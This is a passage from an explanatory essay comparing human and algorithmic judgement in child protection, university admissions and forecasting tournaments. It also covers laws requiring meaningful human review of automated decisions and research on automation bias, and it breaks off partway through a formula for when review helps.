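In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer reports of child abuse and neglect decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 a statistical tool has given them a score based on public records about the family. For the highest scores, the county expects an investigation unless a supervisor approves an override.

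A technical fault made the tool display the wrong score in some cases, which allowed Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) to study how the workers reacted. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could use what the caller had said and look at many of the records themselves, so they had a chance of noticing that a score didn't fit.

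This is good evidence that people can catch some software faults, but weaker evidence that they would improve on a tool that works properly. The researchers defined an error as a difference between the displayed score and the one the tool should have calculated, which leaves out correctly calculated scores that are wrong about a child.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that if Allegheny County had followed its algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. People don't always narrow such gaps. Albright found that Kentucky judges more often overrode a lenient bail recommendation when the defendant was Black.

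A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers made better decisions. If neighbours and officials report Black families too readily, the records will exaggerate the risk to Black children, and the workers may have corrected for this. But if poverty puts more Black children in real danger, some of the children the workers screened out may have needed help. Researchers need to know what happened to the children to tell which explanation is right, but those outcomes depend partly on what the county did.

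### When the decision changes the outcome

The Allegheny tool was built to predict whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. Suppose it gives a family a high score, a caseworker arranges treatment for the father's addiction, and the child stays safely at home. The prediction would count as a mistake, even though the family got the help it needed. It would count as correct if the caseworker had instead removed the child unnecessarily.

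Predicting injuries would be better, but the county also needs to know how much an investigation will help, just as the hospital needed to know how much its free bed would help each patient. Suppose that in 100 families the chance of serious harm to a child is 30 per cent without an investigation and 28 per cent with one, perhaps because the county has no service that would help them. In another 100 families, an investigation reduces the chance from 15 to 5 per cent. A perfect risk score ranks the first group higher, but investigating those families prevents only 2 cases of harm, compared with 10 in the second group.

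Successful investigations can also make the data misleading. If the county investigates all the families in the second group, it will record a harm rate of 5 per cent among them. A model trained on those records may rank them below uninvestigated families whose risk is 10 per cent. If the county then stops investigating the second group, their risk goes back up to 15 per cent.

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties by measuring how giving workers a tool affects children, whatever the tool predicts. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) report such a trial. Child protection workers at an American agency saw an algorithm's risk score only for reports chosen at random. Children whose scores workers saw had roughly 30 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, and the racial gap in investigations narrowed.

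The workers didn't achieve this by simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on other details of the allegations. This is some of the best evidence for sharing a decision, because it concerns real children and a harm that matters whatever the agency does. But serious injuries are rare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Counting injuries also leaves out neglect and the distress that an investigation causes an innocent family. The algorithm didn't decide alone for any group of children, so the trial can't show whether the workers using it did better than it would have done by itself.

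### Choosing a class of students

Selective universities can measure many things about their students, but disagree about which should count. They want students who will get good grades, but also a varied class, good musicians, and people who have done well with few advantages. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at one such university without assuming there was a right decision for each applicant.

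During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers reviewed 19,545 applications alongside a score from 1 to 10. The researchers had built two models using slightly different years of data. The models predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. A lottery determined which model's score the officers saw, so the researchers could test whether an arbitrary choice between two models affected who got in, without knowingly showing officers a worse score.

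Which score officers saw made little difference to admission rates. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the results are also consistent with a gap of about 1 percentage point. Because there are so few places, a gap of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which would matter a lot to her.

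The officers may have sensibly discounted small differences in the score, or they may have paid it little attention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show which. It suggests that people with real discretion who use a score as a rough guide don't necessarily reproduce every quirk of a model. The experiment didn't compare the officers' choices with those an algorithm would have made alone.

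Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the models predicted the university's own past decisions. The data included whether applicants had a family connection to the university, so if earlier officers favoured those applicants, a model that did the same would count as more accurate. The researchers had no outcome like Goldberg's diagnoses to check the models against. The university could have predicted grades instead, but that would have left out most of its other aims.

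### The argument against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think problems like these are too common to treat as separate design mistakes. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticise systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make decisions about that person. Developers usually claim that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws that undermine those claims, and find them across eight real applications.

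The first two flaws, familiar from child protection and health care, are that a good prediction may not tell an institution which action will help, and that the measured target may differ from the real goal. The people in the training data may differ from those the system is later used to assess. Some outcomes are too hard to predict well, however much data a developer has. A system may work worse for some groups in ways that technical adjustments can't fix. People often can't contest the result. Those who learn what raises their score can also raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure, as when an applicant fills her essay with words that the model scores highly.

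Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developers must show how they have dealt with these flaws. If a company says its hiring test is more accurate than managers, an applicant can ask what the test predicts accurately, and the company can't answer with another accuracy figure.

A defender of algorithms can reply that people use proxies too, and seldom say what they are. An admissions officer may treat a confident essay as a sign of promise when it reflects expensive tutoring. A manager may prefer applicants who resemble his younger self. Nobody has written these proxies down, so nobody can test them. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the mistake in the health algorithm because its proxy was stated.

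This reply is strong against anyone who would reject the algorithm without examining the old human process. Several of the flaws affect people as much as models. Admissions officers also learned from earlier applicants, and they can't see far into a teenager's future either. But the reply doesn't show that a system deserves the final say because it predicts well. If the manager and the test both select for the wrong thing, the employer should look for a third option.

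Sometimes the third option needs no prediction. A university could publish minimum standards and draw lots among everyone who meets them. That would remove noise and favouritism and be easy for applicants to understand. It would also give up any useful information from admissions officers or models about who would benefit most, so it makes more sense where neither has predicted this well.

### What better outcome data could settle

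Better records would narrow many of these disputes. Ten more years of follow-up could show whether the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous. Employers could record customer complaints and supervisors' ratings as well as how long employees stay, and hire a few lower-rated applicants at random to learn what the test misses. Child protection agencies could track school attendance and family separations as well as injuries. They could also let the algorithm decide some borderline cases, chosen at random, provided a worker could still act on signs of immediate danger.

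An institution with several imperfect measures can check whether its conclusion depends on which one it uses. If the people a hiring test picks stay longer, produce more and draw fewer complaints than the people managers pick, the case for limiting overrides is much stronger than if the test does better on only one measure. If the test does better on some measures and managers on others, more data will make the disagreement clearer but won't remove it.

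Suppose a university has one place left and two applicants, and perfect data on how each would do. The first would finish with a grade average of 3.8 there and 3.7 at her second choice. The second would finish with 3.3 there and 2.7 elsewhere. Someone who thinks places should reward achievement will admit the first, while someone who thinks they should go to whoever would benefit most will admit the second. Both agree about all four numbers, so neither admissions officers nor a model can use the numbers alone to decide whom to admit.

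## Are people better than AI at judging events without precedent?

Defenders of human judgement expect people to do better than algorithms when an event has little or no precedent. A statistical rule can't use a fact that its designers left out. But a forecasting system built on a large language model can search for recent reports, look up past statistics and reason about both, much as a person would. Such a system might identify a disease as new, and might also predict its course better than a doctor.

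Forecasting tournaments compare people and AI systems directly. The organisers ask both for the probability of future events, then score the answers once they know the outcomes. In one tournament in summer 2026, they asked whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers.

### Scoring a forecast

Another question in 2026 was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated "supply chain risk" on 1 May. Suppose a forecaster gave this an 80 per cent chance. The usual measure of her accuracy is the Brier score, where *p* is her probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

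Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Anthropic did have that designation on 1 May, so she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it had not, she would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Tournaments average the scores over many questions, because even a good forecaster will favour the wrong outcome on some of them.

A forecaster also gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 80 per cent, she expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so. If she claims to be certain, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

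### A human lead that nearly disappeared

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run a series of contests between ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, in its tournaments. It chooses the bots by their results on a separate set of questions. The professionals have three days for each question and can see each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

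These contests use a different score, based on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60 per cent chance, a bot forecast of 49 per cent would score −20, and one of just over 59 per cent would score −1.25.

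| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 |

The bots showed no clear improvement until 2026, when they almost caught up. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The spring contest had only 99 questions, too few to show which team was better or to prove that they were equal.

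Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in spring 2026. This may be partly because they could read each other's forecasts, which gave each of them some of the benefit of working in a team. The bots worked separately and gained more when Metaculus combined their forecasts. The ranking also used total points, which penalised bots for missing questions. One bot had a higher average score than six of the professionals but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. In the summer contest, only four of the ten professionals beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

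Bots have also beaten people in a contest open to both. In the Metaculus Cup decided on 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the developer of the winning bot spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and luck can decide the top places when hundreds compete.

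### A human baseline from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the original comparison, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best AI models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

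As late as October 2025, people disagreed widely about when AI would catch up. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, mention that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the benchmark could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

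Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news arrives. Good Judgment sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. AI developers can keep submitting improved systems, while the human forecasts stay the same.

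The two sides have also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The Metaculus contests largely avoid this problem because the professionals and the bots answer the same questions within a few days of each other. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that people were well ahead. The spring results, published in September, no longer showed a clear lead.

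### Prices that forecasters could copy

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price or crowd forecast for each market question. A system that copies this number can score well without judging the event. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a pure copier would do. Dominus is a pseudonymous analyst who used the institute's published data and scoring code. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores, after adjusting them for difficulty, to a scale on which always answering 50 per cent earns about 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

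index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The basic models got nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and would have done better by submitting it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the price. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest.

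Copying alone therefore doesn't explain the highest AI score. The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. But access to these prices matters for an institution facing something new, because a market price reflects the judgements of many forecasters. A hospital in the first week of an outbreak may have no such price to give its AI system.

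Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about American interest rates. The AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. A week or so before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01. If there had been no cut, their score would have been 1, the worst possible. A single success at such high probabilities is therefore weak evidence about who has better judgement.

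Some AI firms say they can beat market prices. FutureSearch reported a 6 per cent gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI system's forecasts differed from market prices. A few months of profit could be luck, and firms that lose money have little reason to publicise it.

### How new are the questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks market questions test judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment disagrees, citing two of the institute's own examples: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the 2026 World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Uniqueness is a matter of degree, as Knight saw. Each of these events happens only once, but sports and climate records provide plenty of relevant statistics.

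A forecaster writing in Telling the Future (2026) used to think that experience of life gave people an advantage. He now thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He works with Preseen, the company that made the system, but his explanation is plausible. If an unusual event is made up of familiar parts, the forecaster who can examine more of them may do better.

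Progress in AI is a harder test, because historical rates have been a poor guide to it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. He lists among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Some experts reply that many of these errors amount to a single error, because different AI skills tend to improve together. But if the past is misleading here, it misled people as well as machines, as we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise.

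### Longer forecasts

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, but many important decisions depend on what will happen over years. AI forecasters haven't been good for long enough for anyone to test them properly over such long periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead. His view deserves some weight because it goes against the interest of his employer, which sells AI forecasts.

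In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so knowing a field well gave the specialists no clear advantage over good general forecasters. The study doesn't show how AI systems would have done, and three years is short compared with the life of a power station or a pension scheme.

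Researchers could test AI over longer periods by building a system trained only on data from before recent decades and having it predict what happened in them. They would have to make sure that the training data contained no later facts.

### Conditions and causes

Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen if they choose a particular policy. This calls for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reported in 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were working on a new test.

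Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a hospital's managers ban visitors in 80 per cent of severe outbreaks and 20 per cent of mild ones. A ban reduces deaths by a fifth in either case:

| Outbreak | Deaths without a ban | Deaths with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 |
| Mild | 20 | 16 |

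A forecaster who learns only that the managers have banned visitors should think there is an 80 per cent chance that the outbreak is severe, and so expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 16 = 67 deaths. If she learns only that they haven't, she should expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. Both forecasts are correct, but a manager who compared them might wrongly conclude that bans increase deaths, when a ban reduces them from 100 to 80 in a severe outbreak and from 20 to 16 in a less severe one.

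A causal forecast compares the two policies while keeping the chance of a severe outbreak the same. If severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, the hospital should expect 48 deaths with a ban and 60 without one. A forecaster can work this out by predicting deaths separately for severe and mild outbreaks. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a team of people but not an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. The method also depends on a person or system thinking of severity in the first place.

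### Adding a person to the forecast

People might improve an AI forecast even if they are less accurate alone. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 technology ventures then raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most.

The people's rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the final results, compared with 0.74 for the best model. Adding human judgement to the best model's forecasts made them less accurate. This can happen even when the person knows something useful. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 40, a person has one of 100, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their two estimates has an error of:

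(40 + 100 + 2 × 0.5 × √(40 × 100)) / 4 = 51

This is much better than the person's error but worse than the model's. If their errors were unrelated, the average would have an error of 35, and her estimate would be worth including. She could also help in the first case if the institution gave her estimate less weight.

The study covered only 30 ventures, too few to settle how people and AI should share such forecasts. Kickstarter campaigns also have precedents, since a model can learn from thousands of earlier ones. And a venture that raises money won't necessarily become a successful business.

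### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Sometimes the difference between two methods matters less than how badly both perform. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues showed this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. Researchers in 160 teams received almost 13,000 facts about the families, collected by the time the child was nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

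Salganik and colleagues scored the teams' predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average (1 − √0.8). A simple model using four facts about each family did almost as well as the best entries.

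These families weren't living through a new kind of crisis, and the teams had far more data than most welfare agencies, so the result is a reason not to assume that outcomes are predictable in a familiar setting. It doesn't show that people would do better, because the challenge didn't ask teachers or social workers who knew the children for their predictions. But an agency shouldn't give either a model or a caseworker much authority because of foresight that nobody has demonstrated.

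### Why people prefer human judgement when outcomes are uncertain

People often reject algorithms in these conditions, even when the algorithm is the best method available. Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offer an explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the same difference between two bad forecasts.

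Suppose an error feels as bad as the square root of its size. An algorithm predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital and is always wrong by 9 days, which feels like √9 = 3. A doctor is exactly right half the time and wrong by 25 days the other half, which feels like (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 on average. Someone who judges by this feeling will prefer the doctor, although her average error is 12.5 days and the algorithm's is 9.

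If stays were easier to predict, the algorithm might always be wrong by 1 day, while the doctor was right half the time and wrong by 9 days the other half. The algorithm's errors would then feel like 1 and the doctor's like 1.5, so the same person would choose the algorithm. Consistent with this, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. People chose the method that seemed most likely to give a near-perfect answer, and preferred methods whose performance varied more.

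This preference is reasonable if only a near-perfect answer is useful, as when a rescue team has time to search one place. It is a bad basis for planning beds or ventilators, because a large shortage usually does more harm than a small one. An institution should therefore be suspicious if its staff want to take over from an algorithm just because the situation is uncertain. They may be attracted by the chance of getting it exactly right, without any reason to expect smaller errors.

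### What a scored question leaves out

The forecasting tournaments don't show that people should generally keep the final say just because an event is unfamiliar. On short-term questions with clear outcomes, the best AI systems are now about as good as professional forecasters. A doctor who overrides such a system on a new disease should have a reason beyond the disease's novelty, such as a fact missing from the system's information. The evidence for requiring such a reason is much weaker when the system is an older statistical rule. Google Flu Trends, for example, couldn't use written reports that an outbreak had begun out of season.

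But tournament questions are better defined than many real decisions. Organisers have to say exactly what will count as an answer, and they drop questions that turn out to be unclear. Metaculus discarded 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, including one that was too ambiguous to settle. A tournament could ask how many nurses will be off sick next month, but it can't score an answer to whether infected nurses should get beds first. Deep uncertainty can include disagreement about what should be done, which forecasting skill doesn't resolve.

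Someone also has to think of a possibility before anyone can forecast it. Before forecasters gave probabilities for the hantavirus outbreak, the organisers had noticed it and chosen which consequence to ask about. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can write their own forecasting questions and answer them. He sells such systems, and the tournaments don't test whether those questions include the ones people would miss.

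The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test that goes further, using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see what the decision caused, then compare that with the forecasts. They could also change a rule without warning to see whether people or AI systems noticed first. But even a modified game has far fewer possibilities than a real outbreak.

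Outside the game, researchers could run a test in which forecasters write the questions. At the start of an outbreak, doctors and AI systems would read the same reports and each list the ten developments most likely to make the hospital change its plan. Six months after the organisers sealed the lists, independent doctors who didn't know who had written each one would count how many of the developments that mattered it included. If people's lists were consistently better, hospitals would have good evidence for letting people decide which questions to ask about a new problem, even if AI systems then calculated the odds.

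## Do people who hold the final say use it?

A doctor may know something that an algorithm doesn't, but a hospital benefits from her knowledge only if she examines the cases she is sent. Laws on automated decisions are often based on the assumption that someone with the power to reject a result will review it properly first, but they differ on how much review is enough.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

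In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly, such as when software refuses someone credit. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. An institution that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It can therefore let software make all the initial refusals and provide a human reviewer only to those who ask.

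The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's highest court, the CJEU, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

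The ruling that closed this gap, quoted by the law firm Michalsons, holds that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on a description of what banks did in practice, which was to refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Formal authority to ignore a score may therefore matter little if employees hardly ever use it.

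Uber's case is simpler, because the regulator found that nobody was involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, which stopped those drivers from earning through Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

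Uber disputes part of this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling (2026) reports Uber's claims that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also said it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. PPC Land also reports that Uber has appealed, so a court could still overturn the finding.

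The same authority, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, has tried to describe what a reviewer should do, first in a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and then in final guidance published in July 2025. According to PPC Land's summary of the draft, reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that they should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. A benefits official who sees only the claim form couldn't do this for the claimant who can walk 200 metres but then needs two days in bed.

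Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them contest the result with a human. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission has also proposed loosening the EU's Article 22. A right to ask for a human helps only people who know about it, and PPC Land cites Dutch research in which nearly two in five people did not know they had this right.

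Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including many for hiring, credit and public benefits, to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Another article requires the institution using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal on a new timetable, under which these duties start in December 2027 for areas such as employment and education.

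California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights laws, but requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies".

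An earlier version of the California bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the state legislature. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse sets its packers a target of 95 parcels an hour. One packer handles 100, but her scanner misses ten of them, so the system records 90 and recommends dismissing her. A reviewer who opens the same record will also find 90, and could in good faith report having corroborated the result. Under the Dutch guidance, the reviewer would have to look further, perhaps by asking the packer's supervisor or checking the scanner.

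### Why people accept wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that told them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report an event that was visible on the gauges, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer.

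Experts make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
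| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Long experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. Physicians who received sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, while those who received advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73 per cent. This is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers being aware of the problem.

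Workload is one reason people miss an automated system's errors. For *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. They were good at monitoring the engines when they had no other task. Official reviewers usually have other work to do, and they have little reason to expect errors from a good algorithm.

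People are also bad at finding things that seldom occur. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects in a series of pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. As an algorithm improves, its remaining errors become rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

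Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at Polish clinics, before and after the clinics started using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But doctors who rarely work without AI will also have less practice at noticing its mistakes.

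From 2014, Poland's public job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The reasons it heard included lack of time and fear of what supervisors would think. The figure doesn't show how many results the clerks should have changed.

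### Why people reject good advice

People also often make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In the citation study described earlier, physicians who were wrong usually kept their answer when the language model gave the right one without a source. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system's predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave too little weight to predictions that conflicted with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent of their judgement, although both were based on the same scan.

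Doctors who see too many warnings can get into the habit of dismissing them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, because the software warned about trivial risks, but a doctor who has dismissed many useless warnings may not read the next one.

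Automation bias does not appear in every experiment either. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about a public employee after seeing advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one of the experiments, they followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. A reviewer who disagrees selectively can therefore add bias to a result even if she doesn't trust the advice too much overall.

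### When review does more harm than good

Suppose an algorithm gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct results. For each case she reviews, the change in accuracy is:

gain = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

She therefore improves the results only if:

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

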